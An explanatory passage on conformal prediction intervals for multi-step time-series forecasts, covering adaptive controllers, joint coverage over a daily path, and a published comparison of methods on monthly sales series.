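Running a separate controller for each horizon can also give strange results, such as intervals that get narrower further ahead. In a simulation with a nonlinear series, the PID interval for three steps ahead was wider than the one for two steps ahead in only 38% of cases. The AcMCP method adds a scorecaster that uses the dependence between errors at different horizons, and raised this figure to 53%.

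Wang and Hyndman tested both methods on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from 2012 to 2014, with forecasts one to seven days ahead. Coverage for split conformal prediction, its weighted version and ACI fell below 90% in many 100-day windows after September 2014. The controllers largely avoided this by issuing wider intervals. AcMCP's intervals were 19% narrower than those of the multi-step PID method at three days ahead and 22% narrower at seven. Wang and Hyndman advise that, before using such intervals to set reserves, planners check how often and by how much demand exceeded the upper limit on high-demand days.

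### One adjustment for a whole path

The company could run 24 copies of ACI, one for each hour of the next day, each with a target miss rate of α/24. The union bound also applies to long-run averages, because the share of days with at least one miss is at most the sum of the hourly miss rates. But with γ = 0.005, one miss lowers that hour's level from 0.0042 to below zero. Each success then raises the level by only 0.00002, so the hour's interval is infinite for the next 39 days.

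A single score for the whole path avoids this and makes a union bound unnecessary. The company takes the largest scaled error of the 24 hours as the score, runs one copy of ACI at α = 0.1, and records a miss if any hour's value falls outside its interval. The update rule uses only whether each forecast missed, so the proof is unchanged. The share of days with a miss approaches 10%, with at most 21 more such days than the target allows.

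For daily schedules, the company knows the whole path before it makes the next one. If it issues a new 24-hour forecast every hour, the full score arrives 24 forecasts later, and the delay adds to the bound as it does for a single forecast 24 steps ahead. A retailer who forecasts a year of monthly sales waits a year for each full score, so the bound would still be loose after ten years of forecasts.

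This guarantees only average joint coverage. It does not ensure that tomorrow's path has a 90% chance of staying inside its intervals, and the failures may fall on consecutive days.

### A comparison on monthly sales

These methods suit long runs with many outcomes, but many business series are short. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, January 2026) compared conformal methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. All the forecasts came from ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and errors. They ran 12 months ahead, with a 90% coverage target for each month.

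Five methods reached the target:

- split conformal prediction with a separate margin for each horizon
- the textbook intervals that the ARIMA model supplies
- ACI
- AcMCP
- a method that calibrates across many series with the Bonferroni correction.

EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal intervals built into the statsforecast package fell short of their target coverage, and SPCI's coverage was the lowest. Sabashvili kept the default settings for every method, which may explain the statsforecast result, since Lalakiya's audit found that the package used only two calibration scores by default.

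The ranking used the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. At a 90% target, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. The horizon-by-horizon split method, the textbook intervals and ACI were significantly better than the other valid methods, but did not differ significantly from one another in the first comparison. With more series, the split method came first, the textbook intervals second and ACI third.

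The scoring partly explains the Bonferroni method's low rank, because that method is designed to cover all 12 months at once, while the others are designed for 90% coverage in each month.

ACI's third place fits its guarantee. Ten years of monthly sales give only 120 outcomes, and with γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound still allows a miss rate of 27.5% over that period. The working level has little time to reach a better value, yet it still moves after every outcome.
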